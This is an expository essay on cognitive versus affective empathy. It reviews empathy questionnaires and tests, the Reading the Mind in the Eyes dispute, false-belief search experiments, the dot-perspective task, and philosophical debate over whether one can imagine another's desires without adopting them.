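# Understanding Another Mind Without Sharing Its Aims: Cognitive and Affective Empathy

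## Understanding, feeling with and caring about another person

Empathy is a general name for grasping, sharing or responding to what another person thinks and feels. Psychologists usually divide it into cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks, wants or feels, and affective empathy, which is coming to feel something like what the other person feels because they feel it. The division is older than the word, which entered English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, traces the division to Adam Smith, who in 1759 distinguished a quick, involuntary reaction to other people's experiences from the ability to recognise those experiences without sharing them. A further question is whether a person can model another mind in detail, including its aims, without adopting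 any of them.

A detective is investigating a man who sends companies false invoices. From two years of his emails, she knows that he wants enough money to leave the country, that he believes nobody is watching his second bank account yet, and that he is frightened. She predicts that he will empty the account before the weekend. She can predict this without feeling anything herself, though she might catch some of his fear as she reads his late-night messages. She might also care what happens to him, and make sure he gets his heart medicine in custody, without sharing his fear. She might even begin to want him to get the money out, though that would be strange.

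Her understanding of what he thinks and feels is cognitive empathy, which many researchers call theory of mind or mindreading. The part of it that involves correctly identifying his emotion is called affective theory of mind. If she is frightened because he is, that is affective empathy. Two people who jump at the same fire alarm are both afraid, but neither is empathising, because the alarm caused their fear. Empathic concern is feeling for him and wishing that he fare better. It need not match his state, since she can feel tenderness towards a man who feels only panic. Personal distress is her own discomfort at his suffering, which she can relieve by helping him or by leaving the interview room. Endorsement would be adopting his aim, or one of his beliefs, as her own, so that it guides what she does when she is no longer trying to understand him.

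Researchers divide empathy in different ways. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) uses "affective empathy" only for sharing another person's feelings, whereas *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) uses it for caring about those feelings as well. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) notes that some researchers count concern, personal distress and emotional contagion (catching an emotion from somebody) as affective empathy, and that others doubt whether the split between cognitive and affective empathy is meaningful at all. A published result about "affective empathy" may therefore concern shared fear or kindness, and a reader has to look at the test items to find out which. Sunahara and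 colleagues also cite a study of daily life in which perspective-taking, contagion and concern mostly occurred together, and occurred in isolation only 5% of the time.

Affective theory of mind and affective empathy are the pair most easily confused, because both involve an emotion. Affective theory of mind means judging what another person feels, while affective empathy means feeling it too. A detective's judgement that a man is afraid can be true or false whatever she feels herself. Someone can also catch a colleague's mood in a meeting and leave tense, without being able to say who was tense or that anyone was.

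The primatologist Frans de Waal makes a serious argument that contagion comes first, and that we understand what others feel by first feeling it ourselves. If that were the usual route, people who catch emotions easily should also be good at reading them. Sunahara and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Mayukha and colleagues statistically separated concern from contagion. People who reported more concern did better on tests of reading others, while people who reported more contagion did worse. The contagion scores were self-reports, so the study falls short of refuting de Waal's account, but it does not suggest that people who share more of others' feelings understand them better.

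### Telling endorsement from a good model

Endorsement of an aim is harder to detect than a feeling, because a person who models the aim well and a person who holds it can behave alike for quite a long time. An undercover officer who joins a fraud ring, for example, sends false invoices just as the fraudsters do. Researchers can look for three signs that distinguish the two cases, whether the exercise was an investigation, a daydream or a stage role.

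Three signs would suggest that an undercover officer has come to share the aim of the scheme she is investigating. She acts on that aim outside her role, diverting payments on her own initiative when she has no cover to protect. When asked out of role, she sincerely tells somebody she has no reason to deceive that she wants the scheme to succeed. She also still wants it to succeed a month later, after the case has closed.

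What people do, what they say they want, and what stays with them afterward can each mislead when taken alone as evidence that they share another person's aims. Someone may divert payments because she is being blackmailed. People can lie about their aims, and they sometimes act for years on aims they would deny. What persists may not be an aim. For example, an actor who stays gloomy for a week after playing a murderer has kept a mood without coming to want anybody dead. A study that records only what people say or do during the exercise cannot establish whether they have adopted the other person's aims. None of the standard empathy tests measures endorsement, so someone can score high on any of them while rejecting everything the other person wants.

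### What the tests require

Studies throughout this field use Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire in which respondents rate how well each of 28 statements describes them, from 0 to 4. The statements are divided equally among four scales. The perspective-taking scale covers attempts to see things from another person's side, for instance by imagining how one would feel in somebody's place before criticising them. The empathic concern scale covers warmth and compassion towards people in trouble, the personal distress scale covers breaking down or losing control in emergencies, and the fantasy scale covers getting drawn into the characters of novels and films. Perspective-taking is the closest of the four to cognitive empathy, but none of its statements is about whether the respondent understands the other person correctly. Six describe trying, or being willing, to see another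 view, and one describes finding it difficult.

Story tests have right answers because the writer decides what the characters know. In the false-belief story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983, a boy named Maxi puts away his chocolate, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child hearing the story has to say where Maxi will look for it. A child who points to the new place has answered from what she knows instead of what Maxi knows. Most children pass at around four, so the simple version is of little use for comparing adults.

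The faux pas test is more demanding. Participants hear about someone who says something awkward without realising it, such as a guest who calls the curtains hideous in front of the friend who has just chosen them. They then say whether anyone said something they should not have, why the speaker said it and how the listener felt. To answer well, they must recognise that the guest did not know who had chosen the curtains and that the friend was hurt, though they do not have to feel hurt themselves. The test therefore draws on affective theory of mind as well as reasoning about beliefs.

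In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants look at 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Someone who guessed every time would score about 9 out of 36.

The Multifaceted Empathy Test measures how well people identify others' emotions and how they respond to them. Participants look at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. For the cognitive half, they choose which of four words describes what the person feels. For the emotional half, they rate their own response on a nine-point scale, but the wording varies between studies. In *Peripheral oxytocin is inversely correlated with cognitive, but not emotional empathy*, participants rated how strongly they felt the same emotion as the person in the picture. In *Impaired empathy and increased anger following social exclusion in non-intoxicated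 opioid users*, they rated how much they empathised, after being told that this meant "feel what they are feeling". In *Persisting Effects of Ayahuasca on Empathy, Creative Thinking, Decentering, Personality, and Well-Being*, they rated how aroused the picture made them and how concerned they felt for the person. The concern rating measures empathic concern, but all three papers use the heading "emotional empathy". *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* contrasts the test's performance-based components with questionnaires. That contrast fits the cognitive half, where a participant can choose the wrong word, but the emotional half is still a self-report.

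### The dispute over the Eyes test

Researchers have used the Eyes test in more than 1,500 studies and translated it into at least 39 languages, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025). Critics first question how its correct answers were chosen. The test's creators took the photographs from magazines, wrote the words themselves and tried 40 items on 225 people. They kept the 36 items on which at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. The correct answer is therefore the one most people in a British convenience sample chose, whether or not it matches what the person in the photograph felt. On one item in a Chinese study, more than 60% of participants chose a word scored as wrong and fewer than 30% chose the intended one, so the researchers changed the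 key. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures* (Conway, Long and colleagues) raises the same problem for the whole field, since it is unclear how to score mindreading when the correct answer "lacks ground truth".

A second complaint is that the total score may not measure a single ability. Adding up the 36 answers measures one ability only if the answers vary across people in the way a single ability would produce. Higgins and colleagues checked this in nine existing datasets, each with between 558 and 9,267 people. Neither a model with a single underlying ability nor one that sorted the items into positive, negative and neutral expressions fitted any of the datasets well.

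The total score on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test appears to partly reflect vocabulary. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, produced a more coherent short version whose scores were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately related to emotion perception. Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, tested 640 students, whose scores varied with how familiar they were with the words. On a quarter of the items, the students rated one of the wrong words as describing the picture about as well as the right one. Participants receive a glossary, as the review *What Do You Have in Mind?* points out, but reading a definition during a test may not make up for never having used the word.

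Murphy and Hall (2024) defend the test in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*. They argue that an earlier review by Higgins and colleagues confused poor reporting of validity evidence with poor validity, and that scores are generally valid for emotion recognition. The reviewers replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2024) that researchers should stop using the test as a measure of social cognitive ability. The two sides are partly discussing different abilities. Murphy and Hall defend the test only as a measure of matching words to expressions, which is a narrower skill than inferring a plan or a false belief. Even if they are right, an Eyes score does not measure whether the participant shared the emotion. The dispute matters most for clinical claims, because the critics argue in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using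 the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* that doubts about such tests extend to the evidence for theory-of-mind deficits in autistic adults.

### Reading r and g

Studies of empathy often report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so an r of .30 corresponds to 9%. Among the more than 1,100 students who completed Davis's final questionnaire, empathic concern and personal distress correlated at .11 in men and .01 in women. How much concern people say they feel for others in trouble was therefore almost no guide to how distressed they get, though Shukla and Upadhyay write that the two generally correlate negatively. Students who scored higher on perspective-taking also reported more concern,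 with a correlation of about .3 in both sexes, and somewhat less distress.

The standardised difference, g, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that about 69% of the higher-scoring group lies above the other group's average. Davis's test statistics give a g of about 0.25 for perspective-taking and about 0.66 for empathic concern, with women scoring higher than men on both.

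### Self-report and performance

People's descriptions of their own empathy hardly predict how they do on the tests. Sunahara and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found an average correlation of .12. At that level, about 54% of people who score in the upper half on the questionnaire would also score in the upper half on the task, compared with 50% by chance. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-reported cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in performance on cognitive tasks. Self-reported affective empathy was not a significantly worse predictor, so the "cognitive" questionnaires showed no special connection with the ability they are named after.

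Averages of this kind can hide real links, and the pooled results varied widely, from −.24 to .48. In three studies with 2,376 participants in total, Sunahara and colleagues therefore separated perspective-taking from contagion, and contagion for positive emotions from contagion for negative ones. They compared these with performance on tests that ranged from recognising emotions to inferring mental states, and with affect sharing, the degree to which a person's emotions match someone else's. They still found little evidence of any association. How easily people recognised and understood their own emotions was a better predictor of performance. This is consistent with a weaker version of de Waal's idea, in which people draw on knowledge of their own feelings to read others without having to catch the feeling at the time.

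It is less certain why the gap is so wide. Part of the reason is that the questionnaires mostly measure a tendency, while the tasks mostly measure an ability, and someone can try hard to see the other side and still regularly get it wrong. Sunahara and colleagues add that people who describe themselves in general terms rely more on settled beliefs about what they are like than on particular occasions.

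Bad tasks could also weaken the correlation, since random error in either score pulls it towards zero, but random error alone doesn't explain a figure as low as .12. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of about .75 (1 would mean no random error), like Davis's perspective-taking scale, and the task has a reliability of only .56, the lowest figure Higgins and colleagues list for the Eyes test in any sample. The standard correction then raises .12 to about .19, which still accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The tasks could still be to blame if they measure the wrong thing altogether, which the correction cannot fix.

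For now, a questionnaire score for cognitive empathy is best read as a description of what someone believes about themselves. This applies to much of the research on psychopathic traits, including the 14 studies that Shukla and Upadhyay pooled, which measured empathy with questionnaires.

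## Holding a belief in mind without accepting it

A child who correctly says that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the old place has to keep Maxi's false belief in mind without acting on it. If she wanted the chocolate herself, she would go to the new place. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people do this, which differ on whether a belief that someone rejects can still affect what she does.

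*Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind* (Samuel, Lurz and colleagues, 2025) explains the disagreement with an example about buried gold. Suppose Rosa and Ben both see a man bury gold on the west side of a yard. While Ben is indoors, Rosa sees the man dig it up and rebury it on the east side. She now knows that the gold is in the east and that Ben thinks it is in the west. Both want the gold, and Rosa goes out to dig.

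### What Rosa does with Ben's belief

The more widely held account is metarepresentation, which means representing somebody's belief as theirs. Rosa's mind stores something like "Ben believes that the gold is in the west". This is a fact about Ben, so it does not conflict with her own belief about the gold. She uses it to predict where he will dig, and uses her own belief to decide where to dig. Researchers call this separation quarantining, a word they also use for keeping pretence and imagination from affecting real beliefs and actions. If the quarantine is complete, Rosa digs exactly where she would have dug if Ben had seen the move.

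On the simulation account, Rosa uses her own mind as a stand-in for Ben's. She imagines believing that the gold is in the west, lets her ordinary decision-making run on that assumption, arrives at "dig in the west", and attributes the decision to Ben. The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguished this deliberate simulation from a low-level kind that happens automatically, without any thought about beliefs. In both kinds, Rosa's mind briefly contains a state that is about the gold and not about Ben, much like a belief of her own. This state could mix with her real belief and lead her to dig slightly too far west, which Samuel and colleagues call "belief infection".

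In 1998, Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese made a similar argument about movement. When someone watches another person act, similar muscle groups become active in both of them. Gallese and Goldman argued that this makes sense if the observer re-creates the other person's plan in herself, but would be unexpected if she only had a theory about him.

A middle account is that Rosa keeps Ben's belief labelled as his, but it still affects her indirectly. She combines it with his wish for the gold and predicts that he will dig in the west. That predicted movement then competes with the one she is planning and draws her hand westward. If this account is right, the error should appear only when she is planning or making a movement.

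If Rosa dug too far west, that would be evidence against strict metarepresentation, but it wouldn't show whether simulation or action prediction caused the error. Accurate digging is harder to interpret, because someone who simulates Ben but keeps the result from affecting her own plans will dig as accurately as someone who never simulated him, or someone who hasn't thought about him at all.

Simulation is harder with beliefs about beliefs. To work out that John believes that Mary believes the treasure is in the chest, a person would have to imagine being John while he imagines being Mary, and keep both perspectives separate from her own. Samuel and colleagues think this is possible but awkward, since labeling each belief with its holder would prevent confusing them.

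People who use their own minds as models also make the opposite error of attributing their own attitudes to others. Woo and Mitchell, in *Simulation*, asked 193 people across three studies to rate how well 100 statements, such as one about enjoying exercise, applied to themselves and to two strangers from different groups. Participants assumed that the stranger they felt more similar to was more like them, even on matters unrelated to the groups. In the study comparing liberals with conservatives, the two groups actually differed on only eight of the 100 statements. Such projection makes people's picture of someone else less accurate, but it does not change what they themselves believe or want.

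### Looking for a ball in the sand

Samuel and colleagues turned the buried gold example into an experiment. A participant and a second volunteer watched an experimenter bury a ping-pong ball in a 90-centimetre trough of damp sand. The experimenter then moved the ball 50 centimetres while the participant watched. In some trials the volunteer also saw the move, then left the room for about ten seconds. In others the volunteer left before the move and came back believing the ball was still in the old place. The participant then put a finger in the sand where she herself thought the ball was. The ball had started in the old place in both kinds of trial, so her memory of that place could not by itself explain a difference between them.

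In the first experiment, with 34 participants, the volunteers wore coloured gloves. Just before some of the searches, the experimenter asked the participant either what colour the volunteer's glove was or which hand it was on. When the question was about colour, participants' marks were 1.1 centimetres closer to the old place if the volunteer falsely believed the ball was there. When the question was about the hand, the false belief had no such effect. The researchers had expected the reverse, because working out which hand it is requires taking the other person's physical viewpoint, and earlier studies suggested that this makes people blend their own perspective with the other person's. They repeated the experiment with 34 new participants and no gloves, and the false belief shifted the marks about 1 centimetre towards the old place, with 24 of the 34 participants showing the effect.

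A centimetre is about the width of the finger that made the mark, and less than the width of the ball. The statistical evidence was also weak. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The researchers required a factor above 3 to call the evidence convincing, but got 1.3 after the colour question and 2.5 in the experiment without gloves.

They then tested 64 people using a curtain. They suspected that participants' knowledge of where the ball really was had hidden most of the effect, so this time only the experimenter knew. The experimenter buried the ball in view of both people, drew the curtain and told them that the ball had not moved. After the volunteer left the room, the experimenter told the participant that the ball had now moved. In the comparison trials, both of them were told that the ball had moved, so the volunteer had no particular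 belief about where it was. In both kinds of trial, the participant could only guess the ball's location.

If the volunteer's false belief had influenced the guesses, they should have been closer to the old place when the volunteer thought the ball was there. Instead, they were slightly farther away, averaging 31.4 centimetres from it in those trials and 28.3 centimetres in the comparison trials, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The data favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of about three and a half, below the threshold of six that the researchers had set.

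Samuel and colleagues conclude that the three experiments together fit metarepresentation better than simulation, and that the earlier pulls may have been false positives. They give two reasons why the curtain might have removed a real effect. First, participants only heard that the ball had moved, and may have suspected a trick. Second, someone who is guessing may not use the process that turns a belief about an object's location into a search, which is where a simulated belief would interfere.

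The curtain experiment was also imprecise. Guesses varied far more than searches for a ball in a known place, so the experiment was likely to detect a pull only if it was about 8 centimetres or more. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a pull of 1.8 centimetres towards the old place to a shift of 8 centimetres away from it, which includes the 1-centimetre pull found in the earlier experiments. The result is good evidence against a large pull, but it doesn't show whether the 1-centimetre pull was a fluke.

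### People who have just been thinking about the belief

Participants in these experiments were not asked to think about what the volunteer believed. In a separate experiment, participants accurately reported the volunteer's false belief when asked, so they could track it, but they may not have done so when they only had to find a ball. If they ignored the belief, their accuracy in finding the ball might not show how well people keep a belief they are using separate from their own beliefs.

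Speiger, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence that altercentric biases in a continuous false belief task depend on...*, come closer to testing this. Their participants watched online videos in which, for example, a squirrel buried a nut and wind then blew the nut somewhere else, either in front of the squirrel or while it was facing away. After a 20-second distraction, participants clicked where the nut was. In a separate block of trials, they clicked where the squirrel would look, which required them to reason about its belief.

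In the first experiment, clicks on the nut's location shifted towards the place where the animal or child in the video wrongly believed the object to be. Only people who had already done the block about beliefs showed evidence of a shift. Their clicks were off by an average of 28 pixels, and the two hiding places were about 360 pixels apart. The shift disappeared when the researchers excluded clicks on the wrong side of the screen, so some participants may have been answering the question from the previous block.

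To rule that out, the researchers added comprehension checks and reran the experiment with 157 people, who all did the block about beliefs first. Overall, the evidence was against a shift. Among the 78 who had started with the false-belief videos, there was a shift of 6 pixels (Bayes factor 3.2), but only after the researchers excluded clicks on the wrong side. Speiger and colleagues treat this as a replication, but it is a weak one, because the shift in the first experiment depended on wrong-side clicks, while the shift in the second appeared only without them.

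A shift of 6 pixels is about 2% of the distance between the hiding places, and a centimetre in the sand is roughly the same proportion. Speiger and colleagues think the effect, if it is real, depends on whether the other person's belief has recently mattered to the participant. This would explain why three earlier online experiments by Haskaraca and colleagues (2023) found no pull, since most of their participants had not been reasoning about beliefs beforehand. Samuel and colleagues instead suspect practice effects. Someone who has spent several minutes setting aside her own knowledge may keep doing so, or may just have the first location fresh in her mind. On either explanation, people who model another mind on purpose, as a detective does, seem more likely to be pulled towards a false belief than people who merely stand beside someone who holds one.

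### The chimpanzees

Chimpanzees appear to show a stronger pull. Samuel and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Lurz and others in which each chimpanzee knew that food had moved from one hiding place to another. When an onlooker had missed the move, the chimpanzees' searches were biased towards the old place, and a significant proportion of the chimpanzees searched in that area. The bias disappeared when the onlooker had also seen the move.

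The sandbox paper, which Lurz also co-wrote, offers a tentative explanation for the difference between the species. Simulation may have evolved first, and it may be the only way chimpanzees can understand what others believe. Humans may have added metarepresentation for beliefs, possibly with the help of language, and kept simulation for feelings and physical viewpoints.

It is too early to rely on that explanation. The chimpanzees knew where the food was, and the people who showed a small pull in the sand experiment also knew the location. The people who showed no pull were guessing from behind a curtain. The chimpanzee and curtain results therefore differ in what the searchers knew as well as in their species. A curtain experiment with chimpanzees, if someone could devise one, would be a fairer comparison.

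### Counting dots next to somebody else

Much of the earlier evidence that other people's perspectives intrude on our own comes from the dot-perspective task, which Samson, Apperly and colleagues introduced in *Seeing it their way* (2010). Participants see a picture of a room with red discs on its walls and a computer-drawn person, the avatar, facing one wall. Before each picture, they see a digit and a word indicating whether to answer for themselves or for the avatar. They then press a button to indicate whether the digit matches the number of discs visible from that perspective.

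Suppose one disc is in front of the avatar and another is behind it, so that the participant sees two discs and the avatar would see one. Participants were 48 milliseconds slower to confirm that they themselves saw two discs in this case than when the avatar could see everything they could. The slowdown was 37 milliseconds when they answered for themselves throughout a block of trials, and 21 milliseconds when they never had to answer for the avatar. There was no significant slowdown when a rectangle replaced the avatar. Samson and colleagues, who tested 16 people in each experiment, concluded that adults quickly work out what someone else can see and have difficulty ignoring it.

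The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a simpler explanation in 2014. An avatar that faces left draws people's attention to the left, without their having to work out what it sees. This helps if all the discs are there, and slows people down if they have to look back for one on the right. Heyes calls such processes submentalizing, because they can look like mindreading without involving any thought about minds. Researchers have found comparable slowdowns with arrows and even a desk fan, which supports her explanation. They have also blocked the avatar's view with barriers or opaque goggles, which should remove the effect if it depends on what the avatar can see. This removed the effect in some experiments but not in others.

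Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, tried to remove the effect of attention by showing the room before the digit, so that participants were looking at a digit in the middle of the screen when they had to respond. In their direct comparison, the slowdown was 83 milliseconds with the original order and absent with the new one. They attribute about 92% of the original effect to attention. However, the new order may also hide an effect of working out the avatar's view, because participants had more than a second to resolve any brief conflict this caused before the digit appeared and the timing began.

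Participants still made more mistakes when the avatar saw a different number of discs, whichever order they were given. But an arrow caused similar mistakes, and the avatar did so only when people had to switch between its perspective and their own. Gardner and Thorn therefore attribute the mistakes to the effort of keeping two sets of instructions apart. *Beyond avatars and arrows* used an unfamiliar object that participants believed was either an alien or a mineral formation, and it too interfered with their answers only when they were switching. This makes it more plausible that practice effects were at work in the squirrel videos, as Samuel and colleagues suspect, since those participants had also just been answering for somebody else.

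Other findings make it doubtful that the effect is automatic. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which the slowdown was no longer significant once the researchers removed the word "YOU" from the start of each trial. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports no slowdown in newly sighted children, schoolchildren or adults who did a simplified version of the task.

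Attention to direction may still not explain everything. *Oxytocin-induced modulation of explicit and implicit visual perspective taking* found a larger slowdown with an avatar than with an object, and *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an earlier experiment in which a human figure interfered more than an arrow or a coloured block did. In *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task*, an imaging study of 82 adults, the avatar but not the arrow engaged parts of the brain network associated with thinking about minds. People may well think about the avatar's mind but be slowed down by something else.

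Even if they do, the task concerns sight. An avatar that can see only one disc need not believe there is only one, so its limited view is not a false belief. The closest equivalent for beliefs is a 2010 experiment by Kovács and colleagues, described by Speiger and colleagues. Participants noticed a ball behind a screen more quickly when an onlooker wrongly expected it to be there. Critics attributed this result to attention as well, but a later study did not support them.

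### Why beliefs are an easier case than aims

The adults in these experiments could keep a false belief in mind with little or no effect on their own searches. Some searches in the sand were biased towards the place where the volunteer thought the ball was, but even these adults put their fingers within a few centimetres of the right place, and nothing suggests they would have told anyone the ball was where the volunteer thought. By the signs that distinguish endorsing a belief from modelling it well, they had not adopted the volunteer's belief.

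But none of these experiments gave the two people different aims. The participant and the volunteer differed only in what they knew. Both had to find the ball, just as Rosa and Ben both want the gold. Suppose instead that Ben wants to sell the gold abroad and Rosa wants it to go to a museum. Metarepresentation extends easily to this case, because Rosa can store "Ben wants to sell the gold" as another fact about Ben. It is less clear how simulation would work here, because philosophers disagree about whether a person can imagine having someone else's desire without being moved by it.

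Beliefs can also be checked against facts in a way that aims can't. Rosa saw the gold being buried on the east side, so if she started to drift towards Ben's view, she would correct herself by remembering what she saw. But if she began to find his plan attractive, nothing she saw in the yard would help her decide whether to want a sale or a museum. Measuring the distance between a finger and a ball would not reveal such a change either.

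## Imagining a desire without acting on it

A person can vividly imagine wanting revenge without harming anyone. Suppose an actor called Adam is playing Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago is a soldier whose general, Othello, has promoted another man over him, and he suspects Othello of sleeping with his wife. He takes revenge by convincing Othello that Othello's own wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. For three hours Adam talks and moves like a man who wants Othello ruined. But Adam bears no grudge against Joseph, who plays Othello, and drives him home after the show.

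### The pretend tea party

Much of the work on this puzzle starts from children's games. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a two-year-old "fills" two toy cups with pretend tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it, puts it back and asks which cup is empty. Both cups have been empty all along, but two-year-olds point to the one he turned over.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler identified two features of pretend games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) illustrates with a child's tea party. Mirroring means that pretend events follow the rules of real ones even when nobody has specified what happens, so tipping a "full" cup empties it. Quarantining keeps those events inside the game, so the child does not expect spilled pretend tea to make the real table wet. Quarantining sometimes fails, as when someone who has imagined a tiger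 in the kitchen is reluctant to go in.

Children can do this from an early age. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) reports that many start to pretend by about 15 months, and even then they show few signs of thinking that a toy really has its pretend properties. Most can take a full part in make-believe by 24 to 28 months.

Adam's performance has both features. Once Iago has planted Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, Iago no longer has it, because objects behave the same way in the play as in Adam's own life. And although Iago suspects that Othello has slept with his wife, Adam does not leave the theatre believing this about his own wife.

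### A separate store for imagined premises

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain how one mind could do both. They start from the common view that people act on beliefs and desires, and add a third store, the Possible World Box, which holds descriptions of how things would be if some premise were true. A "box" refers to a mental state's function, not necessarily to a place in the brain. Applied to Adam, their model works as follows.

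1. Adam puts a premise in the box, such as "I am Iago, and Othello has promoted Cassio over me".
2. His ordinary beliefs join it there, except for those that conflict with it. The system that revises his beliefs when he hears surprising news keeps "I am an actor" out of the box, but leaves it among his real beliefs.
3. His ordinary powers of inference get to work on the contents. If Othello trusts Iago and is quick to jealousy, he will be easy to mislead. This conclusion goes back into the box and does not become one of Adam's beliefs.
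4. A further process fills in whatever does not follow from the premise. A child with a banana for a telephone has to decide who is calling. Shakespeare made most of these decisions for Adam, who still chooses how long to look at the handkerchief.
5. Adam forms an ordinary belief based on what is in the box, for example "if I were Iago, I would take the handkerchief now". He also has an ordinary desire to behave much as Iago would, so he takes it.

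On this account, Adam never wants revenge. "I want Othello ruined" is one line in a description of Iago, and Adam acts because he really wants to act like the man described. He doesn't want to act exactly like him, though. When Iago stabs Emilia, Adam uses a blunt blade because he also wants the actress to be all right.

Nichols and Stich saw the same restraint when they asked ten students to act out scenes. One student, pretending there was a burglar in the basement, touched the 9-1-1 buttons on a telephone without pressing them. Another, playing a waiter, pretended to behead a customer with an imaginary sword and said afterwards that he would never be so careless with a real one. The students also said they had never thought they were really in a restaurant. These were informal examples, not an experiment. They illustrate quarantining well, but they are weak evidence that a desire to imitate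 drives pretence, because every rival account also has to explain them.

The case for a separate store is stronger. Nichols and Stich compare such a store with a simpler idea they find in the work of Robert Gordon and John Barker, that a pretender just adds the premise to his beliefs. Adam would then believe both that Othello had wronged him and that Othello did not exist, and he would still believe both after the show. Gordon and Barker could mark the pretend beliefs so that they stop counting when the show ends. But Nichols and Stich point out that if marked beliefs work differently from all the others, they are already in a separate store.

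### The case for imagined desires

Other philosophers, including Gregory Currie, Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, think this account leaves out the wanting. They propose that people have imagined desires, which are to desires what imaginings are to beliefs. Doggett and Egan call them "i-desires".

In *Desire-Like Imagination*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Amy Kind distinguishes having an imagined desire from imagining that one has a desire (Kind, 2016). Adam can imagine that he wants revenge in the way he might imagine that he has a limp, as a fact about the man he is playing. An imagined desire for revenge would be more like wanting it. If he wanted Othello jealous in this way, he would also come to want the handkerchief as the means, and Othello's ruin in the play would satisfy him.

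One argument for imagined desires is that people can become absorbed in pretending. Doggett and Egan (2007), in *Wanting Things You Don't Want*, describe someone playing a bank robber who points a finger like a gun and announces a robbery. It seems wrong to say that she first consults her beliefs about how robbers behave. The philosopher David Velleman similarly objected that explaining a child's game by a desire to imitate something makes the child "depressingly unchildlike", since she would be thinking about the game from outside it.

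Kind replies in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire* (2011) that the beliefs and desires need not be conscious. Spelling out anyone's reasons makes them sound calculating, just as explaining why the class joker told a joke isn't funny. Currie and his co-author Ian Ravenscroft, who believe in imagined desires, agree that Velleman's argument does not establish that they exist. The question is still open. *Imagination and the motivation of social and collective action* (2026), a conference abstract, defends the view that imagining can move people to act, but concedes that recent versions of this view still face the objection that beliefs, rather than imaginings, motivate the action.

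Currie has a better argument, which Langland-Hassan (2020) presents and responds to in *Explaining Imagination*. Currie imagines watching a television drama in which an assassin pursues Margaret Thatcher, and siding with the assassin. If he really wanted Thatcher dead, her death would satisfy him. But he would be appalled if someone murdered the real Thatcher while he was cheering. Currie concludes that his attitude while watching is not a desire for her death.

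Langland-Hassan agrees, but thinks an ordinary desire is enough if it is described more fully. Currie wants Thatcher to die in the drama, just as a voter may want Mike Mulligan to win and be unhappy when Mike Jones does. Each case is puzzling because the description leaves out part of what the person wants. On this view, Adam may really want Othello to fall in the play, and an accident to Joseph would not satisfy him.

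Tragedy makes this reply harder to accept. Many people who watch *Othello* hope that Desdemona will live, yet they would not want Shakespeare to have saved her. If their hope is about what happens in the play, they seem to want the play both changed and left alone. Defenders of imagined desires can say that people want the tragedy as it is and, in imagination, want Desdemona to survive. Kind answers that conflicting desires are ordinary. A mother can want her son to go away to college and also want him to stay at home. The comparison is inexact because the mother is likely to feel torn when she thinks about both desires together, whereas few people leave *Othello* torn about whether it needed a different ending.

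### Why nobody warns Othello

Desires normally lead to action, but theatregoers who hope that Desdemona will live stay in their seats. Currie takes this as a further sign that they do not really want her to live. Kind points out that plenty of real desires lead to no action. Somebody driving to the airport may want her friend's plane to have left on time, though she can't do anything about it now. Kind also borrows the philosopher Peter Carruthers's suggestion that real desires usually produce action only when they combine with real beliefs, and nobody in the audience really believes that a woman is in danger.

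That explains the theatre well, but it doesn't explain what happens when people imagine a real person's desires. A detective who works out what a fraudster will do next knows that his money exists and which account it is in. If she doesn't take it, the reason cannot be that she lacks a belief about it. Either she never takes on his desire, or she takes it on in a form that does not move her to act.

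In her survey, Kind accepts that understanding other people provides a forceful argument for imagined desires, even though she rejects them elsewhere. In her example, Stefanie is playing a board game and has to predict where her opponent will build. Stefanie wants wood and brick, but he may want wheat and ore. If she predicts his move by simulating his situation in her own mind, she needs something to stand in for his desire. She would need no imagined desire if she simply noted that he wants wheat, as she would on the metarepresentation account of belief. Kind adds that even philosophers who favour that kind of account tend to accept that people also simulate.

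Imagined desires seem to need two incompatible features. They must be cut off from action, because someone who simulates a wish for revenge does not take revenge. But they must also be connected to action if they explain why a child who is pretending to be a dog barks. Kind wrote in 2016 that defenders of imagined desires had not adequately dealt with this problem.

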